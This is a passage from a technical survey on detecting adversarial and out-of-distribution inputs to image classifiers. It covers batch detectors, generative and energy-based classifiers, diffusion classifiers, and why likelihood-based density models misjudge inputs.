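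A diffusion model can also help flag attacked inputs. EPS-AD, a detector from 2023, averages the model's scores for an input over many noise levels to get the expected perturbation score. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this detector in *USAD* as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use a diffusion model. An adaptive attack also defeated Yoon and colleagues' simpler test, which used the length of a single score.

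Zhou and colleagues test batches of inputs instead of single images. Their detector, USAD, compares recent queries with a reference set of clean images and asks whether both could come from the same distribution. It uses the classifier's internal features in two ways:

- It measures how widely the features spread across the batch.
- It adds slight noise to each image and measures how the features respond.

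USAD sets its threshold by repeatedly shuffling the reference images and queries together and splitting them at random, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. The threshold limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches. The researchers then attacked each measure with a version of PGD that also tried to make the batch look clean under that measure. The table gives the share of attacked batches that each measure caught when the attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

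| Measure | Oblivious PGD, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% |

The combination withstands attack much better than either measure alone, presumably because hiding one signal makes the other harder to hide. This result is more encouraging than those from adaptive tests of single-image detectors, but it comes from the researchers' own attack.

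An attacker can also avoid detection by mixing attacked images with those of ordinary users. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, USAD caught only 35% of batches, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. Adaptive attacks spread thinly over many queries would probably be even harder to catch. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so the defender still has to find the attacked images. A harmless change in the kind of pictures users send can also set off an alarm.

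USAD contains no generative model. It needs clean images for comparison but does not estimate how probable an image is, so its success provides little evidence about whether a density or score model can detect an attack.

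## Does it help if the classifier is itself the model of clean data?

A classifier that also models its inputs is usually harder to fool than an ordinary one. But most of the robustness of the newest energy-based classifiers seems to come from adversarial training, not from what they learn about clean images.

Most of the defences described so far pair a model of clean data with a separate classifier. An attacker can then look for images that the model accepts and the classifier mislabels. A generative classifier is meant to prevent this by using one model for both tasks.

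### Choosing a label by joint probability

For each label y, a generative classifier computes how probable the image and the label are together:

log p(x, y) = log p(x | y) + log p(y)

It predicts the label with the largest value. A defender can also reject an image whose value is low for every label.

Suppose clean photographs nearly always score above −130 for their own class, and an attacked photograph of a cat scores −160 as a cat and −155 as a dog. The classifier would call it a dog, but the defender rejects it because both scores are far below −130. To succeed, the attacker needs a perturbation that raises the dog score above both the cat score and −130. If the model is accurate, such an image must look much like a dog. An ordinary classifier can't make this check because its label probabilities add up to one however strange the image is.

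Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built such classifiers from variational autoencoders, which explain an image through a latent code z. Computing p(x, y) exactly would mean adding up the contributions of all possible codes. They instead draw ten codes per class from an encoder network and average:

p(x, y) ≈ average of p(x, z, y) / q(z | x, y)

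Here q is the encoder's density for the code. Dividing by q corrects for the encoder sampling some codes more often than others.

Li and colleagues propose three grounds for rejecting an image:

- Its total probability p(x) is low.
- Its joint probability with the predicted label is low.
- Its label probabilities differ greatly from those that clean images of the predicted class usually get.

On MNIST, all the classifiers labelled more than 98% of clean digits correctly. The generative ones withstood attacks better than comparable networks that model only the label, and the rejection rules caught many of the successful attacks. However, the attackers in the main gradient-based tests knew the classifier but not the rejection rules, so those detection rates are weak evidence of how well the rules would work against an attacker who also tries to keep the joint probability high.

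Generative classifiers did much worse on photographs. The two versions that Li and colleagues tried on all ten CIFAR-10 classes got fewer than half of the clean images right. A much deeper model, a PixelCNN++ that takes the label as an extra input, reached 72.4%, still far below the roughly 95% of an ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues therefore ran their attacks on a simpler task, telling aeroplanes from frogs, where the generative classifiers exceeded 90% on clean images. They attacked only the 1,577 test images that every model had labelled correctly.

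For the ten-class task, they combined a generative classifier with features from VGG16, an ordinary image classifier. The combination was far more robust than VGG16 alone against several ℓ∞ attacks. But it still relies on the features VGG16 learned, so if an attacker can make VGG16 produce typical dog features from a photograph of a cat, a model of those features can't detect the attack.

### Analysis by synthesis

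Schott and colleagues used a related approach in 2018, called analysis by synthesis. Their classifier has a generative model for each digit. It searches each model for the image that best explains the input, then picks the digit with the best match. Defense-GAN also searches for a close copy of the input, but it then passes the copy to a separate network that an attacker can fool.

A simplified version that compares plain distances shows why this can work. Suppose the closest generated 3 is a Euclidean distance of 4 from the input and the closest generated 8 is 7 away. A perturbation of length r can change either distance by at most r, so the label stays 3 as long as 4 + r < 7 − r, or r < 1.5. This guarantee needs no assumption about the attacker, but it requires the search to find the closest image every time.

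The gap between the two distances shrinks when most of an image is unrelated to its label. For a photograph, the closest generated cat might be at a distance of 20 and the closest generated dog at 20.4, with most of both distances due to the background. The guarantee would then cover perturbations only up to a length of 0.2, while the 8/255 budget allows lengths up to 1.74.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) describes analysis by synthesis as the state of the art for robustness on MNIST. It says such methods had not scaled beyond MNIST because conditional generative models were not powerful enough. But Fetaya and colleagues argued the same year that conditional generative models are not robust.

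### An energy inside every classifier

To build JEM, Grathwohl and colleagues started from an accurate classifier instead and turned it into a model of images.

A classifier's raw outputs, f_y(x), are called logits. The softmax function turns them into label probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(f_k(x))

JEM uses the same logits to define a joint density over images and labels, with an unknown constant Z:

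p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Adding this up over all labels gives the density of the image alone, p(x) = Σₖ exp(f_k(x)) / Z. The image's energy is therefore:

U(x) = −log Σₖ exp(f_k(x))

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and returns the softmax formula, so the classifier's predictions don't change.

A three-class example shows where the energy was hiding. Each row gives possible logits for the same image.

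| Logits (cat, dog, lorry) | Label probabilities | Energy | Density relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | −2.41 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | −5.41 | 20 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Adding 3 to every logit does not change the label probabilities, but it lowers the energy by 3, which makes the image about 20 (e³) times as probable if Z stays the same. Ordinary training depends only on the label probabilities, so it does not favor either set of logits. Every classifier has an energy, but ordinary training does not train that energy to separate clean images from others.

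JEM trains it by splitting the joint likelihood in two:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The label term is the usual classification loss. For the image term, training lowers the energy of photographs and raises that of Langevin samples, using 20 sampling steps per update. A short sampling run gives a biased gradient, but splitting the loss keeps that bias from directly entering the label term. When Grathwohl and colleagues modelled p(x | y) instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 30.1%.

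With the split, JEM reached 92.9% accuracy. An ordinary network of the same type reached 95.8%, but most of the difference came from JEM's lack of batch normalisation, a common training aid. Removing it from the ordinary network lowered that network's accuracy to about 93.6%. JEM's samples had an FID of 38.4, compared with 25.5 for a good GAN of the time (lower is better).

The energies differed systematically between classes. The 100 most probable images that JEM generated were all of cars, and within a class the most probable images had a centred object on a white background. A defender who used one energy threshold for all images would therefore be more likely to flag a frog in a forest as adversarial than a car on a plain background.

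### What attacks left of JEM's robustness

Grathwohl and colleagues claimed that JEM was considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier, even with no purification. Running one or ten Langevin steps on the input before classifying it made it more robust still. They let PGD use gradients through these steps and averaged over five runs. They also tried two attacks that use no gradients. Both were weaker than PGD, which suggests that PGD's gradients were useful. The tests used 300 images and covered a range of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. For many of those budgets, JEM was less robust than adversarially trained networks.

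Little of the advantage remains at the standard budget of 8/255. In the retest by Hill and colleagues, JEM kept only 9.3% accuracy under PGD, and ten sampling steps hardly helped. This is compatible with the original claim, because an ordinary network fails at very small budgets. A classifier that stays accurate at slightly larger ones can look much better on a curve of accuracy against budget and still fail almost completely at the standard one. *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (2023) calls the improvement from this kind of training slight.

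JEM's training may explain why the gain is small. The label term uses photographs with only a little random noise, so it doesn't directly require the label to stay the same when an attacker changes the image. The image term raises the energy of samples generated from random noise, and those samples may never come close to an attacked photograph.

SADAJEM, a later version of JEM, withstood PGD much better than JEM in the earlier table of energy differences, though an adversarially trained classifier did better still. According to *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), SADAJEM smooths the energy by seeking weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It also excludes altered copies of photographs, such as padded crops, from the image term. Neither change involves attacking images. The smoothing may explain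 much of the improvement, because JEM also learns a density but gains little robustness from it.

JEM's energy is also hard to reproduce. Grathwohl and colleagues report that training regularly diverged. Knopov (2026) replicated JEM in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* and almost exactly matched the original accuracy, at 92.88%, but all four runs later collapsed. In the two collapses recorded in the logs, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% within one pass through the training data. The trigger was probably a stored sample with unusually high energy, which produced an enormous gradient.

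Even before the collapse, the energy was erratic. Knopov tested whether it could be used to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which should be far easier than spotting an attack. In one run, the chance that a random house-number photograph had a higher energy than a random CIFAR-10 image was 42% after 85 passes through the data, 57% after 105 and 50% after 115. The classifier's accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% at all three points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would not have noticed these changes.

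### Adversarial training as energy-based training

Conversely, adversarially trained classifiers can generate recognisable images, although they are not trained to do so. One method starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image to make a chosen label more probable. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure usually produces an image that looks like noise to a person, even though the network classifies it with high confidence as, say, a car.

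Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model*, explain this by writing the attack in terms of JEM's energy. The classification loss is:

−log p(y | x) = −U(x) − f_y(x)

Leaving out the sign function and the budget, a PGD step that raises this loss is:

x ← x − α · ∇U(x) − α · ∇f_y(x)

A Langevin step on the same energy, with fresh noise z, is:

x ← x − α · ∇U(x) + √(2α) · z

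PGD and Langevin sampling both contain a term that lowers the energy, but PGD adds a push away from the correct label, while Langevin sampling adds noise. PGD also starts from a photograph and stays within the perturbation budget, whereas Langevin sampling usually starts from noise. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the PGD attack as a biased way of sampling from the classifier's own model of images.

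The weight update has a similar connection. Maximum-likelihood training raises f_y(x) for a photograph x with label y and lowers f_ŷ(x̂) for a sample x̂ with predicted label ŷ. Adding and subtracting f_y(x̂) splits the difference into two parts:

f_y(x) − f_ŷ(x̂) = [f_y(x) − f_y(x̂)] + [f_y(x̂) − f_ŷ(x̂)]

Averaged over the predicted labels, the gradient of the right-hand bracket is the gradient of log p(y | x̂). Adversarial training follows this gradient when x̂ is an attacked copy of x. The standard version ignores the left-hand bracket, but a variant called TRADES adds a related penalty that keeps predictions for the photograph and its attacked copy similar. In ordinary training, the photograph itself replaces the sample, so the left-hand bracket vanishes and training never exposes the network to images outside the training set.

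This convincingly explains why adversarial training makes a classifier's gradients more meaningful, but it doesn't show that the resulting energy gives an accurate density. Attacked copies lie within 8/255 of a photograph and are a poor substitute for samples from the whole distribution, so "biased" understates how rough the approximation is.

The account did lead to better sampling. Making a label more probable can raise an image's energy, because p(y | x) can rise while p(x) falls. Wang and colleagues removed that effect in one version of their sampler and reversed it in another, so that each step also lowers the energy. A network they trained on adversarial examples without labels reached an Inception Score of 9.61 on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.76 for JEM.

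### How an attack changes the energy

The same formulas show why a classifier's energy can mislead a detector. Suppose an attack changes the logits of a cat photograph as follows:

| | Logits (cat, dog, lorry) | Energy with the label "cat" | Energy of the image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8, 2, 1 | −8 | −8.0 |
| After | 1, 12, 3 | −1 | −12.0 |

The energy with the correct label has risen by 7, but the energy of the image alone has fallen by 4. Under the classifier's own density, the attacked image is therefore more than 50 times as probable as the original. A detector has only the energy of the image alone, so here it would rate the attacked image as the cleaner input. Not every attack lowers this energy, but the PGD step contains a term that tends to lower it. Once the wrong label dominates, further steps mostly raise that label's logit, which lowers the energy.

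Adversarial training should reduce how much an attack changes the energy, because a robust classifier responds little to a small perturbation. But an attack that hardly changes the energy can't be detected from it, so making a single network more robust also makes its energy less useful for detecting attacks.

### Hybrids that train on attacks

If adversarial training already resembles energy-based training, a single network could be deliberately trained to do both. In *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and Rohde trained an energy function by teaching a network to tell real images from images altered by an attack. In 2025, Yin, Zhang and colleagues added a robust classifier to this and called the two-stage method dual adversarial training.

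In the first stage, the network goes through ordinary adversarial training, or the developer starts from an existing robust classifier. In the second stage, training continues on attacked photographs and also shapes the energy:

1. Take images from outside the training set. For CIFAR-10, these come from a collection of 80 million tiny images.
2. Run PGD on them to lower their energy, so that the network rates them as more like real training images.
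3. Train the network to give real training images low energy and the altered outside images high energy.

The loss for the energy is:

−log σ(−U(x)) − log(1 − σ(−U(x̂)))

Here x is a real image, x̂ an altered outside image, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training is much more stable with this loss than with JEM's. JEM pushes down the energy of every real image with the same force, however low it already is. In the new loss, the force on a real image is 1 − σ(−U(x)), which is 0.5 at an energy of 0 but only about 0.007 at an energy of −5, so training barely lowers the energy of such an image any further. The second stage also freezes the batch normalisation statistics, because the altered images keep changing and would otherwise make the energy drift.

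In return, Yin and colleagues accept that their energy function captures where real images occur but not how common they are there. A defender could still use it to reject images outside that region, but not to rank two images inside it by probability.

Image quality improves greatly. Knopov reports an FID of about 9 for the hybrid on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.4 for JEM. On ImageNet, the 2025 paper reports better images than those of BigGAN, a strong GAN, when the model is tuned for generation. The conference version, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026), claims that its model matches a leading autoregressive model and surpasses two strong diffusion models.

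Yin and colleagues also report much higher robustness than earlier hybrids, but JEM is easy to beat. Comparing the network before and after the second stage is more informative. They report that this stage greatly improves generation and has minimal impact on the robust accuracy established in the first. Since the first stage is plain adversarial training, this suggests that learning the energy adds little or no robustness. Instead, it seems mainly that adversarial training helps with learning the energy, because training on attacked photographs made the energy smooth enough that they no longer needed a separate penalty on its gradients.

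The hybrid therefore has few of the practical advantages of a model of clean data. Its developer has to choose a norm and a perturbation budget, run attacks throughout training and, for the energy function, collect outside images. The resulting network can both classify and generate, which is useful but doesn't make it a better defence than the classifier it started from.

Jiang and colleagues also look for a single model that combines clean accuracy, robustness and generation, and they see a trade-off among the three. JEMs classify and generate well but are far less robust than adversarially trained classifiers, which lose clean accuracy and, in their view, lack generative ability. That last point is hard to reconcile with the images that Wang and colleagues sampled from adversarially trained networks. Different sampling methods may explain part of the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues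 found that the method affects image quality.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models generate much better images than the autoencoders that Li and colleagues used, so they are natural candidates for a generative classifier on photographs. d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, describe how one can choose a label. The model must be able to take a class as an extra input. The classifier then works as follows:

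1. Add noise to the image.
2. For each class, ask the model to predict that noise on the assumption that the image belongs to the class.
3. Repeat with other noise draws and noise levels, average the errors for each class, and predict the class with the smallest average.

With suitable weights on the noise levels, the average error is an upper bound on −log p(x | y), up to a constant. If all classes are equally common, choosing the class with the smallest error therefore approximates Bayes' rule.

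The classifier must score every class on the same noise draws. Suppose that on one draw the errors are 0.140 for "cat" and 0.138 for "dog", and on another they are 0.095 and 0.092. "Dog" fits better both times. But if "cat" were scored only on the second draw and "dog" only on the first, "cat" would appear to fit much better, because the errors vary far more between draws than between classes.

The small margins between classes are a reason for caution. The classifier compares upper bounds, and the gap between the bound and the true value can differ from class to class. An attacker can therefore get a cat photograph classified as a dog by making the model's noise predictions slightly worse for "cat" than for "dog", without making the photograph more probable as a dog.

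An attacker can also get accurate gradients more easily than with DiffPure. The classifier's noise predictions don't depend on one another, so the attacker can compute the gradient of each and add them up. The noise is still random, so the attack needs expectation over transformation (EOT).

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. With ten classes and 100 noise draws, labelling one image takes 1,000 passes through the network. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it takes 100,000. A PGD attack with 200 steps multiplies these numbers by 200, and each step also needs gradients. Evaluators may use fewer steps or draws to save computation, and such shortcuts have made several diffusion purifiers look more robust than they were.

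d'Hondt and colleagues compared the cost and quality of several kinds of joint model, including diffusion classifiers and JEMs, on 29 datasets of tabular records. A joint model was rarely better than a separate classifier and generator with the same computing budget, although it often came close. The study included no attacks, so it can't show whether robustness would justify the extra computation.

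## Why can a model with good likelihoods still misjudge an input?

A density model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can give photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than the animals and vehicles. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 and then scored images from SVHN. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Over 3,072 coordinates, the gap is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

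This Glow had learned CIFAR-10 well by the usual standard, since its score was close to the 3.35 of the original, larger version. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders also assigned higher likelihoods to the SVHN house numbers, and the effect appeared with other pairs of datasets. Under a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST digits averaged 1.83, a better score than the 2.96 for clothing. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

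Newer models have the same problem with foreign data, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects its likelihood under diffusion models too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a diffusion transformer can fail catastrophically at recognising foreign data. One of Knopov's runs of JEM, an energy-based model, also failed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Energy worked better on Niimi's tabular records, but he cites the image results as a reason not to rely on energy alone. Researchers are still looking for a remedy for flows, as in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

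### High density, almost no probability

A model can give a point very high density and still never produce anything like it. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, shows how. Its log density is:

log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2 − (3072/2) · log 2π

For a sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1, so it is nearly always close to 3,072. At the origin it is 0, so the log density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. The log densities of samples have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. The origin is therefore extremely atypical, but a detector that rejects only low densities would give it the best possible score.

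Foreign data from a Gaussian with half the standard deviation would have lengths near 27.7 and squared lengths near 768, so on average they would score (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats higher than the model's own samples. Yet the model almost never produces such points because they occupy so little volume. Halving the radius of a shell in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about e²¹²⁹. The density there is e¹¹⁵² times as high, so the inner shell still contains e⁹⁷⁷ times less probability.

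Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that image models behave similarly. They define the typical set as the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the entropy. For the Gaussian, this set is a thin shell around radius 55.4. Glow seems to fit this account in some respects. It assigns images of a single flat colour just 0.59 bits per dimension, a far higher likelihood than any ordinary photograph gets, and it never generates pictures that look like SVHN.

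The 2018 paper offers a related explanation for the high likelihoods of SVHN's house-number images. If two datasets have the same mean and the log density curves downwards around it, the dataset with less variance gets the higher average likelihood. SVHN's pixel values have similar means to CIFAR-10's but about 18% less variance. Reducing the contrast of either dataset also raised its likelihood, as this explanation predicts.

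But lower contrast alone probably doesn't explain the size of the gap. A Gaussian with independent pixel values and CIFAR-10's variances would give SVHN a log-likelihood advantage of only about 270 nats, compared with 2,290 under Glow.

### What a good average leaves open

Maximum-likelihood training rewards a model for the density it gives to clean images. It penalises density elsewhere only indirectly, because the total must be one. That penalty can be tiny. Take a perfect model p of the clean data and mix in 1% of any other distribution q:

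m(x) = 0.99 · p(x) + 0.01 · q(x)

On a clean image, m(x) is at least 0.99 · p(x), so the loss rises by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. On an input from q, m(x) is at least 0.01 · q(x), so its log density is lower than under a perfect model of q by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The same bounds hold for imperfect models. The Glow trained on SVHN gave house numbers an average of 2.06 bits per dimension. A mixture weighted 99% on the CIFAR-10 model and 1% on this one would also give house numbers about 2.06, far better than the 3.46 for CIFAR-10 images. Its average score on CIFAR-10 would worsen by less than 0.00001 bits per dimension. The smaller and larger versions of Glow differ by about 230 nats per image, more than 20,000 times the loss in likelihood from using the mixture.

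About one in a hundred samples from this mixture would show a house number, which someone inspecting them would notice. If the weight on q were 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 1%, nobody would ever see a house number among the samples, yet house numbers would lose only 230 nats of log-likelihood, leaving them at about 2.17 bits per dimension. So neither good samples nor a good average likelihood ensures that a model judges a given input correctly.

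The distribution q is arbitrary, so it could be the distribution of images that some attack produces. The argument shows only that the usual measures of quality can't rule out such a mixture, not that training leads to one.

### A small error next to the data

An attacker can exploit misplaced density only if it lies within a small distance of clean inputs. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case where it does, using data that fill balls and shells around a common centre. The table shows the share of each class's probability in each region for one version in 3,072 dimensions.

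| Distance from centre | Class A, data | Class A, model | Class B, data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00000000000005 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 to 1.01 | 0.9999 | almost 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | almost 1 |

The model fits class B perfectly. For class A, it spreads the probability evenly over the ball of radius 1.01, which leaves almost none inside radius 1 because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. This mistake lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.001 nats per input.

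An attacker moves a class A point from the thin shell into the inner ball, a distance of at most slightly more than 0.01. In the inner ball, class A is 10,000 times as likely as class B in the data, so the correct label is still A. But under the model, class B is almost 200,000 times as likely as class A. The point's log-density under the model rises by about 12 nats, so it passes any test for low density. Nearly half of all inputs are vulnerable to this attack.

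A detector that also rejected unusually high densities would catch this input in this example, because every point in the thin shell has the same density. The log-likelihoods of photographs can differ by thousands of nats, so a rise of 12 nats would not stand out.

The construction proves that closeness to the data distribution, even when measured in both directions, doesn't guarantee that a model can detect attacks. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models make such mistakes.

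### Classes that run together

Fetaya and colleagues tested this with generative classifiers built from Glow. Ordinary likelihood training barely rewards such a classifier for getting the label right, because knowing which of ten classes a CIFAR-10 image belongs to saves at most 3.3 of the almost 11,000 bits needed to encode it. Giving the label extra weight in training raised the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.8% to about 84%. The same change raised a PixelCNN++'s accuracy from 25.5% to 85.8% but worsened its likelihood from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension.

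Even a confident classifier of this kind can't easily detect a wrong label from the joint probability of image and label. If the correct class has a joint log-probability 14 nats higher than each of the others, the classifier gives it a probability above 99.999%. But 14 nats is less than 0.01 bits per dimension, far below the normal variation between photographs, so a cat picture labelled "dog" has an unremarkable joint likelihood.

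The researchers used two attacks against classification and detection together: a gradient attack with an added likelihood term, and the boundary attack, which uses only the system's decisions. The boundary attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves step by step towards the original, keeping that label and avoiding detection.

On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack always succeeded undetected within a Euclidean distance of 0.13, about a quarter of the usual limit, even though the detection threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of clean test images. The gradient attack succeeded undetected only 3% to 6% of the time, so testing with that attack alone would have made the detector look excellent. On MNIST, the boundary attack never got past both parts of the system, even with a distance of 1.5.

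Blending two images from different classes shows why the datasets differ. On MNIST, the blends were much less probable than real digits, and only 0.5% of the paths from one digit to another stayed entirely above the detection threshold. On CIFAR-10, every blend stayed above the threshold, and the blends were slightly more probable on average than real photographs. An attacker can therefore move from one CIFAR-10 class to another without passing through a region of low density.

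The standard Gaussian behaves like the CIFAR-10 model. The midpoint between two samples has a length of about 39, compared with 55 for the samples themselves, so its log density is 768 nats higher. Averaging raises the density because it cancels some of the variation.

To find out what makes CIFAR-10 hard, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Classification accuracy was still 98%, but the images took 4.58 bits per dimension to encode instead of 1.10. Blends between these images showed the same failure as on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that variation unrelated to the label causes the problem, because the classification task had hardly changed. It also suggests why generative classifiers that resist attacks on MNIST have not resisted them on photographs.

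### Why house numbers in particular?

One explanation is that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. Suppose a model gives each black background pixel a probability of 99%, so that it takes 0.014 bits to encode, while every other pixel takes 5 bits. An image that is half background then averages 2.5 bits per dimension, and one that is 80% background averages 1.0. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the share of black pixels and the likelihood in a test with Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. It reports a similar effect in bacterial DNA, where the likelihood depended heavily on the combined proportion of two of the four letters.

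Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, make the same case for complexity in general. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they smoothed random noise in stages by averaging neighbouring pixels. The simpler the image became, the higher its likelihood could be. Because they changed the complexity directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between datasets. It explains how a model ranks images, but not why a model of animals and vehicles gives so much density to house numbers at all.

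Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels depend on each other, because this is easy to learn, and that these dependencies are much the same in all natural images. Detection improved when they changed the architecture to discourage this. Results for Glow are consistent with their explanation. Images of house numbers took 2.06 bits per dimension under the model trained on them and 2.39 under the one trained on CIFAR-10, a difference of only 0.33 bits.

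Still, the design of flows can't fully explain the problem, because PixelCNN, variational autoencoders and diffusion models have it too. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested whether the term in flows that corrects for stretching space caused it. They built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN.

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object to the typical-set explanation, which implies that images of house numbers have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs but occupy too little volume to be sampled. They find it more plausible that the true density of these images is negligible and that the model misestimates it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists this objection alongside the view that low-level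 features dominate likelihoods.

A measurement in *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) supports the objection. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 should map CIFAR-10 images to codes that follow a standard Gaussian, which would give them a length of about 55.4. The average lengths for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA all fell between 42 and 54. The model doesn't place even the kind of data it was trained on in its typical set, so estimation error must be part of the problem. The Gaussian calculation still shows why high density doesn't prove that an input is normal.

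However, a more accurate density wouldn't necessarily make a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes an experiment with a Gaussian model that fitted its training data well. As the researchers made its covariance less accurate, the model became steadily better at detecting foreign data.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) consider an image's local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which it can vary under the model. A region where the model's distribution is very thin can have very high density and hold almost no probability. For example, squeezing a Gaussian to a tenth of its width in one direction raises its peak density tenfold, which adds 2.3 nats to its log density, without adding any probability. Squeezing it in 1,000 directions adds 2,300 nats, about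 as much as SVHN's advantage under Glow. This explains why models don't generate the foreign images to which they assign higher likelihoods. It is also compatible with estimation error, since the model may have put the thin region in the wrong place. Kamkari and colleagues propose trusting a high likelihood only if the local intrinsic dimension is also high.

### Density depends on the coordinates

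Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a problem that better estimation can't solve. A density measures probability per unit of volume, so it changes when someone describes the same data in different coordinates. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, and let y = x³. The density of y is:

p(y) = 2x / (3x²) = 2 / (3x)

The point x = 0.8 has four times the density of x = 0.2 in the first description, but only a quarter of its density in the second. The data and the probabilities of all events are the same in both, but a detector based on density would rank these two points in the opposite order.

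The choice of coordinates matters in practice for images. Files usually store pixel values on a nonlinear scale, and converting them to physical brightness raises each value to a power of roughly 2.2. This conversion increases the log-likelihood of an image whose stored values are all 0.1 by about 5,900 nats more than that of an image whose values are all 0.5. That difference is more than twice the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow.

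PixelCNN depends less on the choice of coordinates because it assigns probabilities to 256 discrete levels, and relabeling the levels doesn't change their probabilities. The spacing of the levels is still a choice. Since PixelCNN also assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers, the choice of coordinates can't be the main cause of that result. But "low density" has no meaning for continuous data without a chosen scale.

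### Three repairs

A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second one that has learned only general features of images. Ren and colleagues train this background model on images in which they have replaced some of the pixels, typically 10% to 20%, with random values. That destroys the objects but preserves the overall statistics. The score is:

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Both models assign high likelihood to a blank area, so it adds little to the difference between their log-likelihoods. The likelihood ratio also doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor.

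Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with a general-purpose file compressor. Their score is the image's negative log-likelihood under the model minus the size of the compressed file, both in bits per dimension. If a house number compressed to 3 bits per dimension and a CIFAR-10 photograph to 5, Glow's scores would be −0.61 and −1.54, and the house number would correctly be rated more suspicious because its score is higher. They report results comparable to or better than other methods.

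Choi and colleagues train five models instead of one and compute a quantity known as WAIC:

WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

The variance term penalises inputs whose log-likelihoods vary across the models. If the standard deviation for an image is 50 nats, the penalty is 2,500, enough to cancel the extra log-likelihood Glow assigns to SVHN images. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows without this penalty made almost no difference in the 2018 study.

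The table shows how often a random foreign image looked more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Normal and foreign data | Model | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 9.5% | 93.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Glow | 7.5% | – | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 8.9% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | Variational autoencoder | 42.3% | – | 76.6% |

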